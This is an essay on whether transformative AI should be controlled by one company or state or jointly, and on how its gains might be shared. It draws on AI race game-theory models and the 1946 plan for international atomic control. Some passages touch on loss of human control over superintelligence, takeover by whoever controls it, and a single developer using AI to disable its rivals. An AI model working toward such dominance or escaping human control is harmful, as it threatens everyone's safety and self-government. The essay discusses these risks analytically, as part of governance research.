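# Exclusive or collaborative control of transformative AI, and who gets the benefits

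## What the question is, and how control and benefit can come apart

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and then AI that can do more. Such systems could greatly shift incomes, access to technology and military power, so it matters who controls them. Some people want one company or government in charge, some want a joint project of many countries or laboratories, and some are content with competing developers. They also disagree about who should get the proceeds.

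In the week of 13 October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff about three possible endgames for AI. The technology news site The Information reported the talk on 19 October in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and other outlets added details.

One ending is an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that monitors how countries use nuclear energy. Developers would keep competing, but inspectors would audit the most powerful systems before release and, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, oversee the world's use of computing power.

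Altman called another ending the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Under this plan, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, the leading laboratories merge, or pool their research in one international consortium that supplies its models to the participating countries.

The "Eliezer plan" has a single developer build AI that can improve itself, use that lead to gain overwhelming economic power, and "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips on which AI systems train and run). The melting need not be literal, since cutting rivals off from chips would be enough. The name is somewhat unfair to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI* traces the phrase about GPUs to his example of what a responsible developer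 might have to be able to do to stop a worse one, and adds that in 2023 he called for a halt to frontier development.

Altman "appeared" to favour the inspectorate, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, which also recalls that OpenAI's leaders proposed such a body in 2023. He said of the single dominant firm, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He had already said at a summit in India in February 2026 that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. Constantin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted the laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards before each step up.

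But Altman also told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors, which is probably the most informative thing he said. A company can easily condemn a monopoly it does not have, but this remark explains why every laboratory might sincerely prefer an inspectorate and still race until somebody sets one up.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy, the labour market and national security profoundly, if people deploy it fully. The definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful thinking work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. (The US administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which is a much wider usage.)

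A project is an organised effort to build AGI, run by a company, a government, or several of them together. Under exclusive control, one company or one government decides how the AI is built, who may use it and where the proceeds go. Under collaborative control, several independent parties hold binding shares in those decisions. Because the shares must be binding, an advisory council that a chief executive can ignore does not make control collaborative, and neither do shareholders without votes, however many there are. An inspectorate that could block a release is an intermediate case, because it would have no say over the price of the product or the use of the profits.

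### How many projects, who governs them, who gains

The number of AI projects does not settle who controls them or who benefits, though people often argue about "one project or many" as if it did. The Demis plan and the Eliezer plan both end with a single project but differ completely in who governs it. The inspectorate keeps many projects, each with an exclusive owner, under a common check. It does not specify who receives the gains, and the merger specifies only that participating countries get the models.

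Gains can reach people through prices and access, wages, profits, taxes and gifts. Most simply, people who buy the product cheaply, or get it free, gain whatever it is worth to them above the price. The number of projects matters here because, as Bostrom points out, competition between several firms selling similar systems may shift to customers much of the profit that a monopolist would have kept. Governments can also withhold access. Bostrom thinks the host country of an AGI company may, on security grounds, restrict sales to foreigners and perhaps sales of the best systems to its own citizens.

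Most people live on wages, the income that AGI puts most in doubt, since by definition it can do much of the work that employers now pay for. "It'll be very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways," Altman said in India, though he expected people to turn to work where human company matters. New jobs at AI companies will not replace much of any lost income if Bostrom is right that these companies will employ few people for their size.

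Profits go to shareholders, so they are distributed unequally. Governments then take part of them in tax, both where the company is based and where its shareholders live, and can spend the money on services or payments, mostly for their own citizens. The remaining route is gifts from companies, charities or rich investors, which leave the decision with the giver. Bostrom gives an extravagant illustration: if one investor ended up owning 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every living person could have ten solar systems. He does not rely on it heavily, because nobody knows how donors would behave after a change of that size.

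AGI controlled by a single company can benefit more people than AGI controlled collaboratively, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one company builds AGI alone, having promised to divide all profit above $1 trillion a year equally among everyone alive. (Bostrom suggested a promise of this kind in 2014 and called it a "windfall clause".) In a year when the company makes $3 trillion, eight billion people receive $250 each. Suppose instead that five governments, with 500 million citizens between them, build the same system together, with equal votes, and divide the same $3 trillion equally among those citizens. Each citizen receives $6,000, and the other 7.5 billion people receive nothing.

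The example is too favorable to the company. Its promise is worth something only while somebody can enforce it, and a firm with sole control of AGI might be very hard to hold to its word. Who controls AGI and who benefits from it are separate questions, but the answer to the first affects how much anyone should trust the answer to the second.

### Bostrom's case for collaboration

The classic argument for building transformative AI together is in chapter 14 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He begins with what he calls a race dynamic, which arises as soon as one project fears that another will overtake it. The rival need not be real. For example, the Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close.

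A project in that position has a reason to go faster and spend less on safety. Projects that joined forces would have much less reason to do either. They could take their time, put more effort into keeping the system under human control, and share ideas about how to do it, which hostile rivals tend to keep to themselves. They would also be less likely to fight. If the winner takes everything, a state that is falling behind may attack in desperation rather than wait for defeat, and the leading state may foresee this and strike first. Bostrom expected rivalry between companies to cause much less direct destruction, and most of the harm to come from neglected precautions.

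He made the claim about wider sharing more cautiously. He granted that a small project under an altruist might share with everybody, so there is no guarantee that a broad one will do better, but he expected it to on average. Each sponsor will insist on at least a fair share for itself, a larger membership gives more outsiders a friend or relative in the project, and the public is likelier to be watching. Sharing equally also takes less from each member of a broad project. If nine-tenths of humanity already belongs, members can raise everybody else to their own level by giving up no more than a tenth of what they hold. The five governments in the example have about 6% of the world's people, and their citizens would have to give up some 94% of their gains to do the same. Both projects count as "joint", but the argument for wide sharing is far weaker for a small group.

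One of Bostrom's reasons for the sponsors to share the benefits is fairness. A superintelligence project endangers everyone, including people who never consented, so everyone should get part of the upside. His other reason is self-interest. The potential gains are so large that most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. This argument is persuasive for people whose wants can be fully satisfied. Bostrom conceded that it is less persuasive for anyone who wants to be the richest person alive, or in a world where money buys extra centuries of life. It seems weaker still for governments that want military superiority, since two rivals cannot both have it.

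Bostrom thought it best to start early, while nobody knows who will win and each party expects to give up little by promising to share. As the finish nears, the front-runner has less reason to sign. Altman's remark about losing ground is roughly what one would expect at that later stage, but several strong laboratories are still in contention, so some of the uncertainty that makes agreement easier remains. Bostrom also saw that collaboration might speed up the work, which would eliminate the extra time for safety.

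He therefore proposed a norm for the present instead of an organisation. Under his "common good principle", developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and guide it by ethics that people broadly agree on. Principle 23 of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers have signed, is similar but adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Both are rules about who gains, so a monopolist could sign either. In *Superintelligence 28*, where an online reading group on the book discussed the chapter, one participant predicted that everyone would support the principle until somebody got ahead, and that the leader would then be unlikely to share.

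### The case against a joint project

People usually complain that joint projects are slow. A software developer in the same reading group argued that the best software comes from small teams who know each other well and work in one office, and that an international collaboration sounded likely to run late, go over budget and deliver something full of bugs. This is an impression from one trade, not a study, but Bostrom has since moved some way towards it. In 2025 he wrote that international organisations are often slow, that a treaty could take a long time to negotiate, and that no international body runs a frontier AI project today. He now prefers companies whose shares people all over the world can buy. Slowness may be a decisive objection for somebody who expects a hostile state to develop transformative AI first, while somebody who mainly fears haste would see it almost as an advantage.

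The problem of secrecy is harder to dismiss. Even in 2014 Bostrom thought that a joint project might have to cut its scientists off from the outside world, except for one carefully vetted channel, and he doubted that anyone could yet achieve the necessary security. In his later paper he raises the difficulty of keeping secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments are also in *Superintelligence 28*, wrote that a highly secretive international effort makes less sense if building AI turns out to be a long and incremental slog. AI has since developed through many commercial releases, which is closer to the process Brundage described, though a final stage in which AI improves itself could still be short.

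Who controls the project also affects who is accountable for the result. When one company runs it, the host government knows whom to order to stop, but when a dozen governments run it, each can block a decision and blame the others afterwards. Bostrom compares fast-moving AI development to a military campaign, which commanders have to direct by judgement because events move too quickly for fixed rules. The comparison favours a short chain of command, though he acknowledges that a great deal then depends on the character of the few people at the top.

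The last worry is that merging all the leading laboratories would create a monopoly, with no rivals to undercut its prices, hire away its dissenters or expose its mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists among the dangers of the coming decades a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. That could be a governing board of several countries as easily as a single chief executive. Bostrom's 2014 chapter contains a partial answer, which is that the sponsors could build the system together but refuse the project any mandate to rule. Whether that refusal would hold depends on whether the sponsors can still enforce it once the project is more capable than they are.

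A milder version of this dispute is already under way. Infobae reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a joint standards body for frontier AI, and that Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Neither company is neutral, since Meta competes with those laboratories and Nvidia sells chips across the industry, but the objection is reasonable whenever a group of incumbents writes the rules for its own market.

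Some people reject all these arrangements and think nobody should build superintelligence for now. Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that it should be prohibited internationally because no known method would keep humans in control of such a system, whoever owned it. Leading AI scientists called for a prohibition in late 2025, as did figures as politically distant as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers want binding limits that could go as far as a ban.

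## A mathematical model of rival teams racing to build AI

Much of the case for collaboration rests on the claim that developers neglect safety when they fear a rival will overtake them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns that claim into a model simple enough to work through by hand. *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016, and several later models build on it.

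### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, which reflects its talent and resources and is fixed during the race. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins.

Only the winning team's AI affects the outcome. It works as its makers intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everybody. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

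Enmity, written e, measures how much worse a team considers a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can have high enmity towards a rival it admires, for example if coming second would bankrupt it.

### When everybody knows who is ahead

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The leader would like to be completely safe, but safety slows it down. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − D.

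Would the runner-up want to? If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to it. If it overtakes, it can expect almost s − D, the chance that its own, hastier AI works. So it holds back as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Any less safety would add risk without benefiting the leader, and any more would give the runner-up a reason to undercut it. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula.

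If the gap D is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. The runner-up's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it holds back (0.5 × 0.6) or overtakes (0.6 − 0.3), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the runner-up could expect nearly 0.4 by overtaking and 0.35 by holding back. With the same gap, the risk is 70% at e = 1 and zero at e = 0.3 or below.

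All these cases have the same number of teams with the same abilities, and differ only in how much the loser loses. If the losers can count on part of the winner's gains, e falls and the leader can be more careful, even if no teams merge. In this model, settling credibly beforehand how to divide the gains makes a disaster less likely, though the division is usually a question of fairness that people tend to put off until there is something to divide.

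The formula can also be used to argue for one side's dominance. Only the ratio of the leader's gap (D) to the enmity (e) matters, so doubling the gap does as much good as halving the enmity. A government might conclude that it should hold its rivals back, but that works only if the rivals' fear of defeat grows by a smaller proportion than the gap.

### More teams, and more knowledge

Armstrong and his co-authors also asked what happens on average, before anyone knows how the teams compare. They drew each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, talent decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little. When μ is close to zero, teams take no precautions at all. For full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

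| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when there are more teams and when teams know more about where they stand. A team that knows it is nearly tied can tell whether a little less safety would change the result, which it couldn't do if it had no idea of its position.

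Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to a little over 1%. Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but knowing everybody's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity and μ are both low. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% when teams know everybody's capability and 56% when they know only their own.

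Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams would usually help, but the effect depends on which teams merge. With three teams of capabilities 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, full enmity, and everything public, the risk is 70%. If the top two merge, the next rival is at least 0.8 behind and the risk falls to 20% or less. If the bottom two merge and reach 0.9, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. A merger of all the leading laboratories would avoid the narrower gap that an alliance of weaker laboratories against the leader would create.

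### Paying the losers

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a clause to the model, with every firm pledging to give away a fraction, p, of its winnings. Firms then have less to fight over, and the enmity that governs their behaviour falls to

e × (1 − p) / (1 − pd).

Here d measures how little the firms value the gifts. It is 0 if they value the gifts as much as their own profits, and 1 if they value them no more than a disaster.

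If D and e stay at 0.3 and 0.5 but the firms pledge half their winnings to causes they quite like (d = 0.2), effective enmity falls to about 0.28. This is less than the gap, so the leader can choose complete safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.65. The leader gains despite giving away half its winnings because its AI is now certain to work.

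Under the formula, enmity does not change if the gifts go to causes that the rivals do not value at all (d = 1). A promise to benefit all humanity therefore does not make the race safer if the other racers are indifferent to humanity. Giving the rivals themselves a stake, perhaps as shareholders, would be more dependable. Bova and his co-authors acknowledge that enforcement is also a problem, and their version of the pledge binds nobody until every competitor has signed.

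The model's results on timing are more encouraging than Bostrom's expectation that the front-runner would lose interest in sharing as the finish approached. In the model, a known leader often still wants to sign the pledge because it leads the runner-up to show restraint. The exception is a leader whose gap is already as large as its rivals' enmity. That leader is completely safe anyway, so the pledge would only cost it money. Unfortunately, its power should also worry everyone else most.

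Governments could instead pay the runner-up. In an article in The Conversation about a model he built with Nicola Dimitri, the economist Wim Naudé suggests that governments offer a second prize by offering to buy something close to a super-AI. In the race model, a prize worth 0.2 to the runner-up would lower e from 0.5 to 0.3, which would eliminate the risk when the gap is 0.3.

In Naudé and Dimitri's own model, teams choose how much to invest rather than how careful to be, and only the most competitive find it worthwhile to enter. A second prize makes them invest more, because they lose less if they fail. Naudé expects this to increase co-operation, but the mathematics does not establish that, and the extra investment might only bring a dangerous AI sooner. He would also tax the winner according to how unfriendly its AI is, at rates that could amount to nationalisation. The government would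 need to be able to measure friendliness and collect the tax.

### Luck, time and inspectors

In the original model the fastest team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage in speed makes victory much more likely. At a decisiveness of 6 on their scale, a team that is faster by 0.3 wins about 86% of the time, compared with 57% at a decisiveness of 1. Less decisive races are usually safer, since cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning. Without luck, their model gives the original formula, D/e.

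Luck also changes the advice about secrecy. Except in highly decisive races, teams are safer when they know everybody's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The paper's example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the United States was hurrying to build a bomb. The example fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the United States had also entered the war by then, which could explain the hurry.

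The race may also have no finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits throughout and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and while the more advanced AI is ahead of it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing development until safety research catches up, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support.

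The firms race if the risk of disaster is low, hold each other to a safe pace without any government if it is high, and may do either in between. The risk needed for restraint is higher than one might hope. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both advance only as fast as safety research. The pair then benefit from restraint only if racing carries more than about a 5% risk of disaster each year. The firms in the model care only about profit, and any concern for other people would lower this threshold.

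Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once and nobody can respond, which is why knowledge of capabilities is so harmful there. Real laboratories respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether they should be open about their capabilities.

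The original model has no regulator either. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race of many rounds in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and careless teams earn nothing if they are exposed. A careless team that is twice as fast as a careful rival takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. Counting only that revenue, a team can expect to earn less by being careless once the chance of exposure exceeds one in four, so an inspectorate could deter carelessness without catching everybody. Safety also does not always slow a team down, since customers may prefer the more reliable product.

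*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race like the ones in these models. Pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but risked losing them their winnings. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the experimenters' prediction. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind, which suggests that the race itself influenced them. The experimenters looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. The risk also fell only on the player who chose unsafe development, whereas an AI disaster would harm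 both.

### Races between states

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Each side values its own capability minus its rival's, weighted by a "rivalry coefficient" that resembles enmity. Both cut safety to the minimum. That result follows almost immediately from the assumption that governments ignore the danger, because the model leaves disaster out of what each side values.

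*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces the danger with a model in which two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model also allows catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

In a simplified version of the model, two equal states compete and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance. Racing is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good victory is, and it is worse than pausing once C exceeds 2.3. Sharing the gains helps here too, because if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold falls to 1.3.

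But if the other state is racing, pausing does not remove the danger, so a state does better to race too. A mutual pause is then possible but depends on trust. With other values in the model, Roussel and colleagues find that racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two sides are nearly level. With still others, a cautious leader pauses while the laggard races on.

They argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They mostly cite open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how the US or Chinese government would weigh the risk in a crisis. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

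None of these models includes war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (October 2026) argue without mathematics that the United States would run three risks by racing China: it could lose, it could provoke a war that might turn nuclear, and humanity could lose control of the AI. A race would encourage armed forces to automate nuclear decisions and would leave each government unsure how strong the other was. Like Bostrom, they consider that a state falling behind might attack, perhaps by striking its rival's data centres. They doubt that leaders would risk this while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction, but think an attack more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

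This is a serious problem for the idea that a bigger lead is safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build up "a healthy lead" and spend part of it on safety if necessary, which is the logic of D/e. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not strike first and Washington would care enough about safety to spend the lead on it. A larger gap gives the laggard less reason to cut corners but more reason to attack. Lower enmity reduces both temptations, so it is not interchangeable with a larger lead.

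They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But a government would want to hide such a programme, so the lack of public signs is weak evidence. If they are right, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing.

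*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that keep learning and can wait until they understand a technology better. A moderately hostile laggard waits unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is not far behind takes the risk instead of waiting, and the danger falls if it catches up, which is the opposite of what D/e predicts.

Rivals that won't slow down might still share what they learn. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Rendall and his co-authors want countries to give away their methods for keeping AI under control, just as the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing these methods requires little trust, because no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. But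 it could backfire. Stafford and his co-authors find that making the riskiest technologies somewhat safer can lead states to use them when they would otherwise have held off.

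## Atomic energy after 1945: one country's monopoly and the plan to share it

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a country winning a race for a decisive technology and then offering to give up its monopoly. The offer failed, and countries eventually adopted a weaker arrangement based on inspection. Proposals for AI borrow from both the offer and the later arrangement.

### A secret project

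The Manhattan Project, which some Americans now want to repeat for AI, produced a working bomb in less than four years. It was about as exclusive as a project in a democracy can be. Officials at first paid for it with money that Congress had voted for other purposes. In 1944 congressional leaders hid another $800 million in a military spending bill, under the heading "expediting production". New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight lawmakers knew what the money was for. Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, recalled in a memo that he and General George Marshall had testified about the project only in closed sessions and off the record.

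As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee on waste in defence spending, which in June 1943 began asking about land purchases for the atomic bomb project's site at Hanford, in Washington State. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked Truman to leave the site alone, and he did. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Truman did not know that the project existed until Roosevelt's death made him president on 12 April 1945, although he had been vice president since January. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than four months later.

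When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin in July 1945, Stalin already knew about it from his spies. Aftergood (2014) notes that the Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. Secrecy hid the project from Congress better than from the Soviet Union, which should worry anyone who would accept less oversight of an AI project in return for better security.

### Allies without enforceable rights

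Britain started the first concerted bomb programme and then moved its experts into the American one as a junior partner, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). It got good formal terms in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill signed. Neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. But Britain let the American president decide what share of any post-war commercial benefits would be fair.

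In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full atomic collaboration would continue after the war unless both decided to end it. According to Wikipedia's *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the American copy of the agreement then went missing among Roosevelt's papers, and American officials were puzzled when the British mentioned it.

Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a further promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. When Britain asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the words covered only basic science. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, protested that Britain had given up its own wartime work and was entitled to the information. A State Department memo by Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the quarrel. Canada had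 a similar grievance. It had given the Americans full information about its own work, and an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River site, according to a Canadian letter in the State Department's files.

Congress cut the allies off from American atomic information with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* explains that the original bill offered some scientific exchange with other countries, but under the final version anyone who passed on "restricted data", civilian or military, could face the death penalty. Congress's atomic energy committee first heard of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, according to Wikipedia's *Quebec Agreement*, so Congress had passed the act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised the allies.

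Britain recovered some access to American atomic information because it had uranium. A temporary deal in July 1946 split new ore equally between Britain and the United States. British stocks grew far beyond what Britain could use, while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks, and in January 1948 the two countries agreed to exchange information in nine areas. The United States got most of the ore from then on. The new terms also replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended its requirement that the United States get British consent before using the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

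The American position had some justification, since the United States had paid for most of the project and the Quebec Agreement was a wartime bargain. But Britain had contributed scientists, sat on the governing committee and obtained three signed agreements, and none of this gave it an enforceable share. Britain had more success with the ore, which the Americans still needed. A government thinking of sending researchers or money to an American AI project should ask what it would still have if Congress changed the terms.

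### The plan for international ownership

While Congress was shutting out the allies, the State Department was considering how to share control of atomic energy with all countries. It requested a plan from a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, a public-power administrator. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was a member, and a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, supervised the board. The resulting plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after the two men who led these groups.

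The consultants first tried to design a system in which countries would renounce the bomb and inspectors would check that they complied. They decided unanimously that such a system could not work by itself. Making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making explosives for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion might need 300 inspectors who knew as much as its operators, and people that good would not want to spend their careers auditing others. As long as each country ran its own plants, countries that suspected their neighbours would have a reason to start a secret programme.

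The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants and do its own research. Since no government could lawfully run such a plant, any plant found outside the authority's control would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. Interesting research would attract able staff. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no one country could seize most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

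Under the plan, governments could still have power stations that ran on "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan*, kept international ownership or management of the dangerous activities, with licences and inspection for the rest. Zaidi and Dafoe note that it left more of the mining and refining to private industry. Baruch also wanted swift punishment for violators, and he insisted that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council should not be able to protect a violator by vetoing the Council's decisions.

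The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system, including its penalties, was working, and Baruch gave no date for this. Meanwhile, other countries would have to open their territory to a survey of uranium deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then abandon the plan with little loss to themselves. The consultants had wanted something like this, as one of their criteria was that the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan failed.

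### Why the talks failed

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. He wanted to keep the veto "in any circumstances", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. In July he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

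Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and reveal its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The veto got more attention than it deserved, because the only real punishment for a great power was war, which a veto could not prevent.

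The Soviet position softened in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his personal files. Even friendly governments thought the Americans too rigid, and Time's *Atomic Age the Inflexibles* reported displeasure in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

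Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The United States was bringing its soldiers home and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the exchanges as a debate in name only. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. If so, the failure is weak evidence about whether joint ownership could work between governments that wanted it.

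In 1946 the United States, which was ahead, proposed the deal, and the Soviet Union refused it because signing would have frozen the Soviet programme while the American bombs remained. This differs from Bostrom's expectation that the front-runner in a race would lose interest in sharing. In 1944, before anyone had a bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. An offer at that point would have avoided the argument over who should disarm first, though Stalin might well have gone on building in secret.

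### Inspection instead of ownership

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years that had produced no lasting settlement. Two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, yet the test surprised most American planners. Hydrogen bombs followed, and stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

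In 1957 governments set up the IAEA, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. It does not own their mines or power stations. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. In return they get access to civilian technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, so the five still have their weapons.

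This is close to the system that Barnard and colleagues had rejected, and some of their fears came true. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea joined the treaty, left it and built a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have built them. Inspection has therefore done better than Barnard and colleagues expected, though American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have wanted their own weapons probably helped too.

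An inspectorate is easier to set up than a joint owner because nobody has to surrender property or profits. For the same reason, it does little to share the gains, so sharing them requires a separate agreement, like the treaty's promise of civilian technology.

### Applying the two models to AI

Altman, who still seemed to prefer an inspectorate in 2026, had proposed one in 2023 in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, written with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. *Governance of superintelligence* called for "something like an IAEA" to inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and to restrict how it deploys its systems, while leaving smaller projects alone. The power to restrict deployment goes beyond the powers of the real IAEA, which can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot shut a reactor. The paper also mentioned the other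 model, in which major governments set up one project and existing efforts join it, but gave no details of who would own it.

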